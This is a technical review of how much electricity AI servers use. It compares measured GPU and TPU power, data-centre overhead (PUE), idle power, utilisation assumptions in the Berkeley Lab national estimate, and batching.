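| Job | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, inference | 97% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, inference | 80% | 53% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, inference | 76% | 36% |
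| EfficientNet-B4, inference | 65% | 57% |
| ViT-Large, training | 93% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, training | 58% | 46% |

ViT-Large consists of a few large calculations that keep the chip fully occupied. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base involve many small ones, and the B300 appears to sit idle between them. It drew little power in these jobs, but it was so slow that the B200 processed two to three times as many images per joule. Zand and colleagues read the sensor of only one GPU in each server and assumed that the other seven drew similar amounts. Their figures leave out power peaks and the server's components other than GPUs.

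Ardestani and colleagues report that a rack of 36 GB200 GPUs would need 72.1 kW if every component drew its maximum. Meta budgeted 49.2 kW, partly because components rarely peak together and partly because it limited each GPU to 960 W instead of 1,200 W. The researchers projected that cutting the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W would reduce a GPU's performance by only 5 per cent, so the site could do more work by running more GPUs at lower power. After measuring a rack during a training benchmark, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 W. At that setting, the rack typically drew close to its budget, at about 1.37 kW per GPU, or 68 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

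Nvidia's own rack design for these GPUs has a higher power figure. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses design powers of 120 kW for a rack of 72 GB200s and 135 kW for the later GB300. These equal 1.67 and 1.88 kW per GPU, including a share of the CPUs and switches. An analyst who used the GB200 figure for Meta's racks would overestimate their power under load by about a fifth.

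### Google's measurements of its TPU fleet

All of these measurements cover particular jobs. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, come closer to a yearly average because they measured the machines Google had in service. They studied five TPU models and counted a host computer and its attached TPU trays as one machine, so a TPU v6e machine has eight chips.

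Each tray's power supply reports the tray's average power every five minutes. Schneider and colleagues summed these readings for each machine, allowing 4 per cent for conversion losses. They then averaged the totals for each machine type over a representative month, such as October 2024. This average includes training, inference and idle time in whatever proportions they occurred.

The fleet mean for a v6e machine was 2,173 W. In two training jobs, each on 32 machines, the average per machine was 2,589 W for reinforcement learning from human feedback and 3,156 W for supervised fine-tuning. A lifetime estimate based on the fine-tuning job would therefore be 45 per cent too high. The older v5e shows a similar gap, with a fleet mean of 1,171 W and an average of 1,728 W in the same fine-tuning job.

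Schneider and colleagues argue against estimating energy from TDP because actual power depends so much on software and on how busy the machines are. They found that TDP was two to six times the actual average power of Google's TPUs. This is a far bigger gap than Newkirk and colleagues found for H100s, but the H100 figures are averages during training jobs, while the TPU averages also include quiet periods. TDP is still useful for sizing circuits and cooling, and as an upper limit when nothing else is available, but Google's results are strong evidence that it is a poor guide to a server's lifetime electricity use.

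The fleet average comes only from Google, whose TPUs may be busier or less busy than other operators' GPUs. If the v6e data are from October 2024, they predate the chip's release to cloud customers that December. Multiplying one month's average by six years assumes that machines stay equally busy as they age. The measurements could also be too high, as Meta's power supply readings were, although Google's sensors may not have the same bias.

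The study's lifetime electricity use per chip is easy to check. Dividing 2,173 W by eight gives 272 W per chip, including a share of the host. Google's service life of six years is 52,560 hours, and its data centres use about 10 per cent more electricity than their computing equipment:

0.2716 kW × 52,560 h × 1.10 ≈ 15,700 kWh

Dividing the study's lifetime electricity emissions for the chip, 5,759 kg, by its location-based emission factor of 366 g/kWh gives almost the same result, 15,735 kWh.

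An estimate that counted the TPUs but left out the host would miss 44 per cent of the machine's electricity. Without the host, mean power is 153 W per TPU, which would give about 8,850 kWh over six years.

### Power usage effectiveness

The factor of 1.10 in that calculation is Google's average power usage effectiveness (PUE) for 2024. At that level, each kWh of computing requires another 0.1 kWh for cooling and power losses.

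Smith and colleagues model an average ratio of total power to computing power of 1.145 for American data centres that served AI equipment in 2024, and 1.45 for all American data centres that year. They expect the overall ratio to fall to 1.36 by 2030, mainly because more of the country's servers will be in efficient AI facilities. At its GB200 site, Meta planned for 0.3 MW of cooling and other mechanical power for every 2.7 MW of computing equipment, which implies a ratio of 1.11 at maximum load. Cooling power sometimes exceeded the planned amount in summer.

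The choice of PUE matters most when an analyst applies a general average to an AI facility. Using a PUE of 1.45 instead of 1.10 raises the estimate by 32 per cent, while 1.145 raises it by only 4 per cent.

Server fans cool the equipment, but their power counts as computing load because operators measure that load where electricity enters the server or rack, before it reaches the fans. Latif and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this distorts comparisons between air and liquid cooling. Suppose an air-cooled server draws 6.2 kW and the building uses another 1.24 kW to support it. The total is 7.44 kW and the PUE is 1.20. If liquid cooling cuts the server's draw to 5.2 kW and the building still uses 1.24 kW, the total falls to 6.44 kW but the PUE rises to 1.24. The building looks less efficient although it uses 13 per cent less electricity for the same work.

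Multiplying GPU power by PUE adds the building's cooling but leaves out the server's fans, so PUE does not correct an estimate that covers only the chips.

PUE also gets worse when a hall is partly empty. Transformers, backup power systems, pumps and large fans use some electricity however few servers are running. If that fixed overhead is $F$ and the rest of the overhead is a constant share $v$ of computing power $P$, then

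$$\mathrm{PUE} = 1 + v + \frac{F}{P}$$

As an invented example, a hall designed for 10 MW of computing has a fixed overhead of 0.5 MW and a variable overhead of 10 per cent of the computing load. Its PUE is 1.15 when full and 1.35 when only 2 MW of equipment is running. A new hall can therefore have a poor PUE for months while the operator installs servers, even if the design is good. Adding a 10 kW server at the 2 MW load would raise overhead by only 1 kW, although multiplying by PUE would assign it 3.5 kW of overhead.

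### What the studies leave out

Power figures for AI hardware differ widely in which equipment they include, so analysts need to check what a figure leaves out before multiplying it by PUE or comparing it with figures from other studies.

| Study | What the power figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zand and colleagues | One GPU | Rest of the server, network, storage, building |
| Luo and colleagues | Whole two-GPU server, with fans | Network switches, separate storage, building |
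| Latif and colleagues (2024) | Whole eight-GPU server, with fans | Network switches, separate storage, building |
| Newkirk and colleagues | Eight-GPU servers, with a share of the network in jobs on several servers | Separate storage, building |
| Schneider and colleagues | TPUs and host, plus building overhead through PUE | Network and rack equipment, separate storage and supporting servers |
| Smith and colleagues | Servers, storage, network and building (modelled) | None of these categories |

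PUE counts networks and storage as computing, so applying it to an estimate for GPU racks alone does not add the electricity they use. Smith and colleagues attribute 4.5 per cent of the electricity used by all American data centres in 2024 to networking. The share is higher in a large training cluster, where GPUs constantly exchange data. At Meta's site, the network that links the GPU racks needs 11.1 kW for every two racks, or about 11 per cent of the racks' own power. Ardestani and colleagues allow roughly another 10 per cent for storage and other supporting servers. Including both would raise an estimate based only on that site's GPU racks by about a fifth, before any allowance for the building.

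## Idle power

An AI server that is doing no useful work can be in any of several states, and it draws a different amount of power in each.

| State | What is happening |
|---|---|
| Off | The server can do no work, though a small controller usually stays on so that staff can restart it remotely. |
| Asleep | Most components are off or at very low power, and the server needs time to wake. |
| On with no job | The operating system is running, but no program has loaded anything onto the accelerators. |
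| Loaded and waiting | A model is in the accelerators' memory, ready for the next request. |
| Stalled | A job holds the accelerators, but they are waiting for data or for other machines. |

Only the last three count as idle, because an idle server is on and ready. The formula should exclude hours when a server is off, and sleep needs a separate, much lower power figure.

An empty GPU draws far less power than one with a program loaded. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power and activity of 756 Nvidia GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. During one job on an L40S GPU, power stayed at about 110 W through pauses of around ten seconds when the chip was almost inactive. It fell to about 35 W only when the program ended. In a separate test, they left a program loaded but inactive for up to 2,048 seconds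 (34 minutes), and neither the GPU's power nor its clock speed fell.

### What an idle server uses power for

Much of a loaded GPU's idle power depends on its clocks, the signals that set the pace of its circuits. When Lei and colleagues cut the compute clock of a loaded, inactive L40S to its minimum, power fell from 105 W to 61 W. Lowering the memory clock as well reduced it to 35 W, the same as an empty GPU. The remaining 35 W includes the power needed to refresh the memory and the power lost to leakage, the small current that passes through transistors even when they are not switching.

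Measurements from two sites suggest that more than half of an idle AI server's power goes to parts other than the GPUs and CPUs. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for each idle H100 GPU and 64.1 W for each idle CPU in a supercomputer's four-GPU servers. Eight such GPUs and two such CPUs would draw about 710 W. The eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven drew 1,860 W when idle, which leaves about 1,150 W for its 1.5 TB of main memory, fans, links between GPUs, network cards and power conversion losses. This split is rough because the two sites use different CPUs.

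Some server parts draw nearly the same power whatever the server is doing. Fan and colleagues found that in Google's 2007 servers, the power drawn by disk drives varied by less than 30 per cent with activity, and the power drawn by motherboards hardly varied.

Operators could save power by switching idle machines off or lowering their clock speeds, but either would delay the next answer. A server that has been off must start up and copy the model, which can be hundreds of gigabytes, back into GPU memory. Changing a GPU's clock speed takes roughly 1 to 500 milliseconds, according to research that Lei and colleagues cite. They hypothesize that GPU clock speeds stay high so that work can resume quickly after short pauses. Operators also keep spare servers running for peaks in demand and breakdowns.

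### Is it 20 or 50 per cent of rated power?

Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20 per cent of its rated power, based on the Brookhaven measurement. Industry experts told them that the share could reach 50 per cent in commercial data centres, particularly those running inference services that have to respond quickly. The experts said operators may change the factory power settings to keep servers in a more active state. A hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the 20 per cent figure, but did not confirm that it still holds once customers install and manage the machines. Smith and colleagues kept 20 per cent in their main case and used 30 per cent, the share they assume for conventional servers, in a high scenario.

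The Brookhaven figure is a whole-server reading from a single machine. Latif and colleagues list 1.86 kW for an "idle node", without giving a duration. Newkirk and colleagues describe the reading as a stable 1.8 kW, taken with air cooling at 24°C, but use 1.86 kW as the idle term in their power curve. The 1.86 kW value is 18 per cent of the server's 10.2 kW rating and 22 per cent of the 8.43 kW it drew in the stress test.

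Neither paper mentions a model in GPU memory, so the server was probably on with no model loaded and no job running. The reading is good evidence of idle power in that state, but the experts were describing servers with models loaded and settings chosen for speed. Measurements of individual GPUs give some idea of the difference in power.

| Hardware and state | Power | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
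| H100 GPU, no job | 72.5 W | 10% of TDP |
| L40S GPU, nothing loaded | about 35 W | 10% of TDP |
| L40S GPU, loaded but inactive | 105–110 W | 30–31% of TDP |
| B200 GPU, loaded but inactive | about 218 W | 22% of TDP |
| Server with eight H100 GPUs, idle | 1.86 kW | 18% of rated power |

The L40S percentages use its TDP of 350 W. The B200 figure follows from Lei and colleagues' estimate that the GPU uses 0.00267 kWh in a 44-second pause.

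These two GPUs draw 22 to 30 per cent of their TDP when loaded but inactive. An H100 that did the same would use about 80 to 140 W more than an empty one. With eight such GPUs, the Brookhaven server would idle at 2.5 to 3.0 kW, or 25 to 29 per cent of its rated power, close to the 30 per cent in Smith and colleagues' high scenario.

To reach 50 per cent, the server would have to idle at 5.1 kW. If the GPUs accounted for all of the increase over the Brookhaven reading, each would draw nearly 480 W. That seems very unlikely for an idle chip, because it is slightly more than the H100s in the air-cooled server in *Cooling Matters* averaged while training Llama 3.1 8B. Faster fans and CPUs held at high speed could account for part of the increase. The cluster that Lei and colleagues studied already used performance-oriented settings, but their energy figures cover only the GPUs, so a higher idle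 draw from the fans and CPUs remains possible.

The experts may also have been comparing idle power with working power. In that cluster, loaded but inactive GPUs drew about half as much power as active ones, so 50 per cent would be about right. Or they may have meant lightly used servers rather than idle ones. The two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested drew 86 per cent as much power at one request per second as at 16.

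This evidence supports assuming that an idle server draws 20 per cent of its rated power with no model loaded and 25 to 30 per cent with one loaded. Smith and colleagues cite no measurement that supports 50 per cent.

The assumed idle power affects estimated electricity use most when utilisation is low. If a server rated at 10.2 kW draws 8.4 kW at full load and its power rises linearly with utilisation, raising the assumed idle power from 20 to 30 per cent of the rating increases estimated yearly electricity use by 25 per cent at 20 per cent utilisation. Raising it from 20 to 50 per cent increases the estimate by 74 per cent. At 80 per cent utilisation, the increases are only 3 and 9 per cent.

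### Google's figure of 60 per cent

Schneider and colleagues' study of Google's TPUs reports that underused machines draw about 60 per cent of their average power when idle. This figure is a share of average power, whereas the 20 per cent figure is a share of rated power. A server rated at 10 kW that averages 3.5 kW over the year and idles at 2 kW draws 20 per cent of its rated power when idle, or 57 per cent of its average power.

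Converting one to the other requires the ratio of average to rated power:

$$\frac{P_{\text{idle}}}{P_{\text{rated}}} = \frac{P_{\text{idle}}}{\bar{P}} \times \frac{\bar{P}}{P_{\text{rated}}}$$

The thermal design power (TDP) of Google's TPU machines is close to their rated power and two to six times their average power. Sixty per cent of average power is therefore 10 to 30 per cent of rated power. An appendix to Schneider and colleagues' study gives a narrower range for the ratio of TDP to average power, two to three, which raises the lower figure to 20 per cent. This resolves the apparent conflict with the Brookhaven result.

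The Google figure isn't independent support for 20 per cent, because it comes from the 2007 study by Fan and colleagues, which covered general-purpose servers rather than TPUs. The study found that idle power was generally at least half of peak power. Average power in its server groups was 60 to 78 per cent of peak, so a server idling at half its peak would draw 64 to 84 per cent of the average. The figure also can't be used to settle the dispute between 20 and 50 per cent, since both are shares of rated power.

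### Idle time inside running jobs

Data from the university cluster show how much GPUs idle while jobs hold them. Lei and colleagues counted a GPU as loaded but inactive if its computing and memory activity stayed below 5 per cent, and its data transfers below 1 GB per second, for at least five seconds. The table covers jobs that lasted at least two hours.

| State of the GPU during a job | Share of time | Share of GPU energy |
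|---|---|---|
| Nothing loaded | 24% | 7% |
| Loaded but inactive | 15% | 10% |
| Active | 61% | 83% |

A GPU can have no program loaded during part of a job because some jobs start with long preparations, such as downloading a model. While a program was loaded, GPUs were inactive for about 19 per cent of the time, and this inactive time accounted for 10.7 per cent of the energy they used. The energy share depends somewhat on the minimum length of pause counted, which is five seconds here. It rises to 13.9 per cent with a one-second minimum and falls to 8 per cent with a ten-second minimum.

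Idling was much more common in online services than in other work. GPUs in serving jobs were inactive for 61 per cent of their loaded time and used 48 per cent of their energy while inactive. In training jobs, the shares were 13 per cent of time and 6 per cent of energy. Idle time also varied widely between jobs, and 15 per cent of the long jobs were inactive for more than half of their loaded time.

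The researchers could not see users' code, so they looked at what each GPU was doing just before it became idle. In 48 per cent of cases, it had been exchanging a lot of data with the rest of its server, and in 17 per cent the server had been using the network heavily. Another 33 per cent of cases followed a burst of computing. This suggests that many GPUs were waiting for data, but it does not prove the cause.

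A university cluster may not resemble a commercial service, so Lei and colleagues also replayed requests to commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Alibaba's Qwen models. They sent requests with the original timing and length to a 13-billion-parameter model running on L40S GPUs. The GPUs used 7 per cent of their energy while inactive in the replay of a Qwen chat service, and 65 per cent in the replay of an Azure coding service. The coding requests were short, so the GPUs finished them quickly and spent most of their time waiting.

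These tests counted every gap between requests, including those under five seconds, and kept the number of GPUs fixed. A company that switches GPUs to other work when demand falls would have less idle time. The results show that idle energy can be large in commercial inference, but they do not show what share is typical.

### Who should be charged for idle electricity

The electricity a GPU uses while stalled during a job clearly counts toward that job, because no one else can use the GPU at that time. It is less clear to whom the electricity should be attributed when a server is waiting for its next job or request.

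An analyst can assign the electricity that servers use while idle to the operator, who decides how many machines to keep on. This makes sense for estimating the effect of one extra prompt, which does not cause the idling. Alternatively, the analyst can divide this electricity among all the tasks that use the servers, for example in proportion to their computing time. This is fairer for comparing whole services, because a service that needs a lot of spare capacity uses more electricity than one that can keep its machines fully used. It also makes the tasks' footprints add up to the servers' footprint.

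Counting a busy training server's idle electricity towards its training jobs adds only modestly to their footprint. Suppose the Brookhaven server trains models for 6,000 hours a year at 7.79 kW, its average in the Llama 2 run, and idles at 1.86 kW for the other 2,760 hours. Training uses about 46,700 kWh and idling 5,100 kWh, so including the idle electricity raises the jobs' footprint by 11 per cent.

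*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (2022) is an early example of accounting for idle consumption separately. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat attributed 24.7 tonnes of CO2e from training the 176-billion-parameter language model to "dynamic" consumption, which they calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by the GPU's TDP. Idle consumption added 14.6 tonnes, or 37 per cent of the 39.3 tonnes from electricity. Manufacturing the equipment brought the total to 50.5 tonnes.

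That study uses "idle" in an unusual sense, to mean mainly the baseline power that servers draw whenever they are on, even while running a job. An estimate that covers only the GPUs needs a baseline like this added. A measurement of the whole server during the job already includes the baseline, so adding it would count it twice.

Google includes idle machines in its estimate of the energy used by a single prompt. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (August 2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues estimate that the median text prompt to the Gemini apps uses 0.24 Wh. Active accelerators account for 0.14 Wh, their host CPUs and memory for 0.06 Wh, idle machines for 0.02 Wh (about 10 per cent of the total) and the building's overhead for 0.02 Wh.

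The idle machines in Google's estimate are spare capacity that it keeps ready for failures and peaks in demand. Google probably counts the energy used during short pauses in the servers that answer prompts as part of the active machines' energy. The 10 per cent is therefore not comparable with the 48 per cent that Lei and colleagues found for serving jobs, which covers only pauses in GPUs with a program loaded.

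### Ways to reduce idle power

A power cap like Meta's 1,020 W limit on each GPU saves energy only when the chip is working hard. It does little to reduce idle power, because a B200 draws only about 218 W while waiting.

Lowering the GPU's clock speeds during pauses is more effective. Lei and colleagues wrote a simple controller that waits for about three seconds of near-zero activity, cuts the clocks to their minimum and restores them when work resumes. They tested it on an L40S with the Azure coding requests. The delay in the table is the time within which the GPU completed 95 per cent of requests.

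| Setting | Average GPU power | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal clocks | 123.9 W | 2.31 s |
| Lower compute clock | 96.4 W (−22%) | 2.99 s (+29%) |
| Lower compute and memory clocks | 82.2 W (−34%) | 6.03 s (+160%) |

Lowering the compute clock alone seems better, since it gives about two-thirds of the saving with less than a fifth of the added delay. The coding service had the most idle time of the five that Lei and colleagues replayed, so busier services would save less. The percentages also apply only to the GPU, and the saving would be a smaller share of the whole server's electricity unless the fans and CPUs slowed down too.

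Consolidation means sending work to fewer GPUs so that the others can idle. In a test with eight GPUs, concentrating the coding requests cut total GPU energy to 56 per cent of the level with an even spread, although average utilisation barely changed. The 95th-percentile delay rose by 80 per cent with four GPUs handling most of the requests and by 93 per cent with two. The lightly used GPUs also ran at reduced clock speeds, while those in the even spread did not, so consolidation alone may not explain the whole saving.

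Sleep states could save more power per machine, but most pauses are too short for them. Lei and colleagues found that half of the inactive periods in the university cluster lasted nine seconds or less, and 90 per cent lasted 44 seconds or less. Only 1 per cent lasted longer than about 14 minutes. In 2007, Fan and colleagues similarly found that Google's servers were often lightly loaded but seldom completely idle. Sleep is therefore more practical for spare servers than for those handling occasional requests, and consolidation can help by creating longer quiet periods.

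Hardware that draws less power when idle could save energy without adding delay. Fan and colleagues calculated that if their servers idled at 10 per cent of peak power instead of half or more, energy use would fall by 35 to 40 per cent for three well-tuned Google services and by more than half for a complete data centre with a mixture of work. Those percentages do not apply to AI servers, which already idle at a lower share of peak power.

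### EU limits on idle power

The European Union's ecodesign rules for servers, Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/424, have limited idle power since March 2020. As adopted, they exempt high-performance computing servers and servers with integrated accelerators from the idle limits. Most eight-GPU AI servers probably fall under one of these exemptions, but it is less clear whether servers with GPUs on removable cards do. The European Commission has been reviewing the regulation, and an amendment could narrow the exemptions.

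Extending the limits to AI servers might still leave out much of their idle power. The regulation counts a server as idle when its software has finished loading and no work is pending, and a standard test would probably measure a server with no model loaded on its GPUs. A server could pass that test and still draw considerably more power in service, when its GPUs hold a model and keep their clock speeds high between requests.

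## Utilisation in training and inference

A server's utilisation affects how long it idles, and therefore how much idle power adds to its footprint. There is little measured data on utilisation, and the term has several meanings.

### Four meanings of the word

Suppose a company reserves an Nvidia H100 GPU all day for a chatbot. Requests arrive one at a time and keep the GPU working for 12 of the 24 hours.

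| Meaning of "utilisation" | Value for this GPU |
|---|---|
| Allocation: share of time for which someone has reserved the chip | 100% |
| Duty cycle: share of time for which the chip is busy | 50% |
| Average computing load, on a scale from idle to full load | up to 50% |
| Share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed | about 0.2% |

The last figure is so low because the chip has to read the model from memory to produce each token, and with a single request it performs only about one arithmetic operation per byte read. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, calculate that an H100 needs about 214 operations per byte to reach its top speed. The memory bandwidth is therefore fully used while most of the arithmetic circuits are idle.

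The power formula should use average computing load. If the chatbot's server idles at 2 kW and draws 8 kW when working, a load of 50 per cent gives an average of 5 kW. The allocation figure would instead give 8 kW, and the share of peak arithmetic would give barely more than 2 kW.

Operators can measure duty cycle more easily than load, so it is a common substitute. Schneider and colleagues found that the power of Google's TPU machines closely followed their duty cycle during two training jobs. The substitution works if "full-load power" in the formula means the power the server draws while doing its real work. It can fail when a chip is counted as busy but is doing very little. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, point out that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it. An A100 GPU has 108 computing units,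 and the tool can report 100 per cent utilisation when a job uses only one of them.

These measures also differ widely in commercial fleets. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that jobs in Google's internal TPU fleet had all the chips they needed more than 95 per cent of the time. Schneider and colleagues' figures for lifetime emissions and emissions per operation imply that Google's TPUs averaged only about 10 to 22 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, including idle time. Using 95 per cent in the power formula would probably overestimate electricity use, while using 10 per cent would probably underestimate it.

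Data-centre planners also use "utilisation" to mean the share of a site's electrical capacity that is in use. In *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates*, Tyler Norris (2025) gives the example of a site whose peak demand is 80 per cent of its rated capacity and whose average demand is 90 per cent of that peak. The site uses 72 per cent of its capacity on average, but this figure does not measure how hard its servers are working.

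### Why training keeps machines busier

Training jobs do not have to return immediate answers, so an operator can queue them and start the next one as soon as machines become free. A large job also gives its chips steady work for weeks. Wongpanich and colleagues found that training jobs on Google's TPUs spent more of their allocated time making progress than serving jobs did, which they attribute to the constant demand of training and the changing demand of users.

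Training still has interruptions. Chips wait while a job starts up, loads data or saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its progress. A single hardware fault can stop thousands of GPUs because they work in step. Norris cites Meta's Llama 3 405B training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,000 H100s. Work done between the last checkpoint and a failure is lost, but the formula should still count the energy it used, as power readings do.

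An online inference service needs enough machines for its busiest moments, because its users expect an answer within seconds. Demand falls at night and varies from second to second. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes production GPUs at the Chinese technology company Tencent that often switch between fully busy and idle. Sudden demand can fill a GPU's memory as well as its computing units, so operators keep some of both in reserve.

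Inference can be queued like a training job when no user is waiting for the response, for example when a company wants a model to summarise a million documents by the end of the week. In the university cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, GPUs running such batch inference were inactive for 12 per cent of the time they had a program loaded, about the same share as in training and far below that in online serving. An analyst therefore needs to know whether a workload has to respond immediately, as well as whether it is training or inference.

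### The Berkeley Lab model

Smith and colleagues build their national estimate for the United States from the following inputs. ASICs are custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

| Input | Main case | Other values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators shipped per year | just over 7 million in 2024, 19 million in 2030 | 15% fewer of all types, or 15% more ASICs |
| Service life of AI servers | 5 years | 4 and 5.5 years |
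| Rated power | from specification sheets and analysts' estimates | none |
| Idle power, share of rated power | 20% | 30% |
| Utilisation in training | 80% | 75% and 85% |
| Utilisation in inference, 2030 | 20% | 30% |

The shipment figures are forecasts from market analysts. Recent forecasts for 2030 are as little as half the earlier ones because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips, although expected revenue has risen. The model treats every advanced GPU shipped after 2026 as equivalent to Nvidia's B300.

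For servers with accelerators, average power is

$$\bar{P} = T_{\text{op}} \times \alpha P_{\text{rated}} + (1 - T_{\text{op}}) \times P_{\text{idle}}$$

where $T_{\text{op}}$ is the fraction of time spent working and $\alpha$ is working power as a share of rated power. This is the straight-line model with one useful refinement, which is that a working server draws less than its rating. In the main case, the average peaks at just over 2 kW for servers with four GPUs and just over 1 kW for those with two. The average for ASIC servers rises from 950 W in 2024 to more than 2 kW in 2030.

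The biggest change since the previous edition, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, is in the utilisation assumed for inference. That edition assumed 40 per cent, after conversations with industry experts. Experts have since told Berkeley Lab that the real figure is probably much lower because companies size their inference systems for peak demand. Smith and colleagues now assume that AI inference servers are about as busy as ordinary servers in company data centres, with utilisation reaching 20 per cent by 2030. Several experts agreed, but Smith and colleagues say they still lack verifiable data. The 2024 edition tested only values between 37.5 and 42.5 per cent, a range that excluded the figure Smith and colleagues adopted 18 months later.

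The new edition gives these totals for all American data centres in 2030:

| Scenario | Electricity use | Change from main case |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| 15% more ASICs | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Service life of 4 years | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| Inference idle power and utilisation both 30% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
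| All high values together | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

Raising the idle power and utilisation of inference servers has the largest effect of any single scenario. It increases data centres' share of American electricity use from 11.8 to 14.2 per cent. AI servers use about 357 TWh in the main case and 461 TWh in this one, and building overhead accounts for the rest of the increase. Both cases have the same machines, so they need grid connections of the same size.

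The scenario raises both idle power and inference utilisation, and the formula can separate their effects. Smith and colleagues assume that training accounts for about a fifth of AI server power in 2030, which makes average utilisation 32 per cent in the main case and 40 per cent in the high case. If working power is 80 per cent of rated power, close to the Brookhaven stress test, raising idle power alone increases the AI servers' electricity use by 17 per cent, and raising inference utilisation alone increases it by 12 per cent. Together they add 28 per cent, which matches the increase in average server power that Smith and colleagues report. On the same assumptions, returning inference utilisation to the earlier figure of 40 per cent while keeping idle power at 20 per cent would add about 24 per cent.

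### Measurements that test the assumptions

The data from Lei and colleagues are probably the best available test because they separate types of work. The table shows the share of time that GPUs were active while they had a program loaded. The last five rows come from replays of requests to commercial services.

| Work | Share of loaded time active |
|---|---|
| Training, university cluster | 87% |
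| Batch inference, university cluster | 88% |
| Online serving, university cluster | 39% |
| Qwen chat | 86% |
| Qwen reasoning | 82% |
| Azure chat | 71% |
| OpenAI chat | 28% |
| Azure coding | 24% |

The training result is compatible with Berkeley Lab's 80 per cent. The training result excludes hours when a GPU had nothing loaded, and would be lower if it included them. The results for online services are all above 20 per cent, and the university's 39 per cent is almost the same as the figure Berkeley Lab abandoned.

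However, these results probably overstate average load. Lei and colleagues set a low threshold for counting a GPU as active, so a lightly loaded chip counts the same as a fully loaded one. The replays lasted 30 minutes each and did not include a quiet night. A commercial fleet also has spare machines that receive no requests, and Berkeley Lab's average has to include them. The type of request also affected load in the replays. Reasoning models take a long time to answer, which keeps GPUs busy even when requests are far apart.

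Liu and colleagues ran lower-priority work in the gaps left by online services on 8,054 production GPUs at Tencent. Over one week, this work occupied the GPUs for an average of 34.6 per cent of the time, so the online services can have kept them busy for no more than about 65 per cent. That limit is well below the assumed figure for training, but it is above both 20 and 40 per cent, so it does not help to choose between them for inference.

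Sheinberg and colleagues recorded activity on 319 A100 GPUs at Princeton University every tenth of a second for ten days in autumn 2024. They measured the share of each GPU's computing units in use, a stricter measure than duty cycle, and found an average of 29 per cent. Half of the jobs averaged less than 5 per cent. Demand was still high, with a median wait of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, so long queues do not reliably indicate high utilisation. The result is weak evidence about commercial AI training, because chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for 61 per cent of the reserved time and computer science for only 5 per cent.

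Electricity use provides another check that does not depend on how "busy" is defined. During the study by Lei and colleagues, the university cluster's GPUs used 41.6 per cent of the energy they would have used running constantly at their thermal design power. In the Berkeley Lab model, the average American AI server draws 39 per cent of its rated power in 2030, if working power is 80 per cent of rated power. The similarity is reassuring but could be a coincidence, since the first figure covers only GPUs at one university and the second covers whole servers across the country.

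The measurements support a large gap in utilisation between training and online inference. They do not establish 20 per cent as the right figure for inference, so an estimate for one server should probably use at least two values, 20 and 40 per cent. No large operator appears to have published a year of utilisation data for its inference servers.

### Energy per unit of work

Higher utilisation raises a server's yearly electricity use but lowers the energy behind each piece of work. The work done in an hour is proportional to utilisation, so energy per unit of work is average power divided by utilisation:

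$$\frac{\bar{P}}{u} = (P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{idle}}) + \frac{P_{\text{idle}}}{u}$$

The first term is the extra energy the work requires, which does not change with utilisation. The second is the idle power spread over the work, so it doubles when utilisation halves.

The table applies this to a server that draws 10 kW at full load and 2 kW when idle. One unit of work is what the server does in an hour at full load.

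| Utilisation | Average power | Electricity per year | Energy per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 kW | 24,500 kWh | 28.0 kWh |
| 20% | 3.6 kW | 31,500 kWh | 18.0 kWh |
| 40% | 5.2 kW | 45,600 kWh | 13.0 kWh |
| 80% | 8.4 kW | 73,600 kWh | 10.5 kWh |
| 100% | 10.0 kW | 87,600 kWh | 10.0 kWh |

At 20 per cent utilisation, the server uses about 1.7 times as much energy per unit of work as at 80 per cent (18.0 kWh compared with 10.5 kWh), although it uses less than half as much energy over the year. Raising utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent saves 5 kWh per unit of work, while raising it from 80 to 100 per cent saves only 0.5 kWh.

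This example treats full-load power as equal to rated power, as many simple estimates do. If full-load power is instead 80 per cent of the rating and idle power is still 20 per cent, the ratio rises to about 1.9. At the same site, PUE and carbon intensity multiply both results equally, so the emissions ratio is the same as the energy ratio.

A server can have a low yearly footprint because it is hardly used. If a buyer compares two servers on their yearly totals, the one with the lower assumed utilisation has an advantage unrelated to its design. Comparing emissions for the same amount of work avoids this problem.

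### Batching

Batching means processing several requests at once. When a language model generates text, the chip can read the model's weights from memory once and use them to produce the next token for every request in the batch. Each extra request adds some arithmetic, but most of the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle.

Siavashi and colleagues measured how much of the H100's computing capacity goes unused when it handles few requests at once. The chip does matrix arithmetic in blocks of 64 rows, and each request fills one row. With one to eight requests, only 1.6 to 12.5 per cent of each block holds real data, but the chip processes the empty rows too. With 32 requests, the blocks are half full. In one 14-billion-parameter model, measured utilisation of the computing units reached about 72 per cent with 32 requests, compared with an average of 9 per cent for small batches.

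Higher utilisation is likely to reduce the energy used per token. In tests by Luo and colleagues on a two-GPU server, energy per token fell by about 70 per cent as requests became more frequent, because output rose much faster than power.

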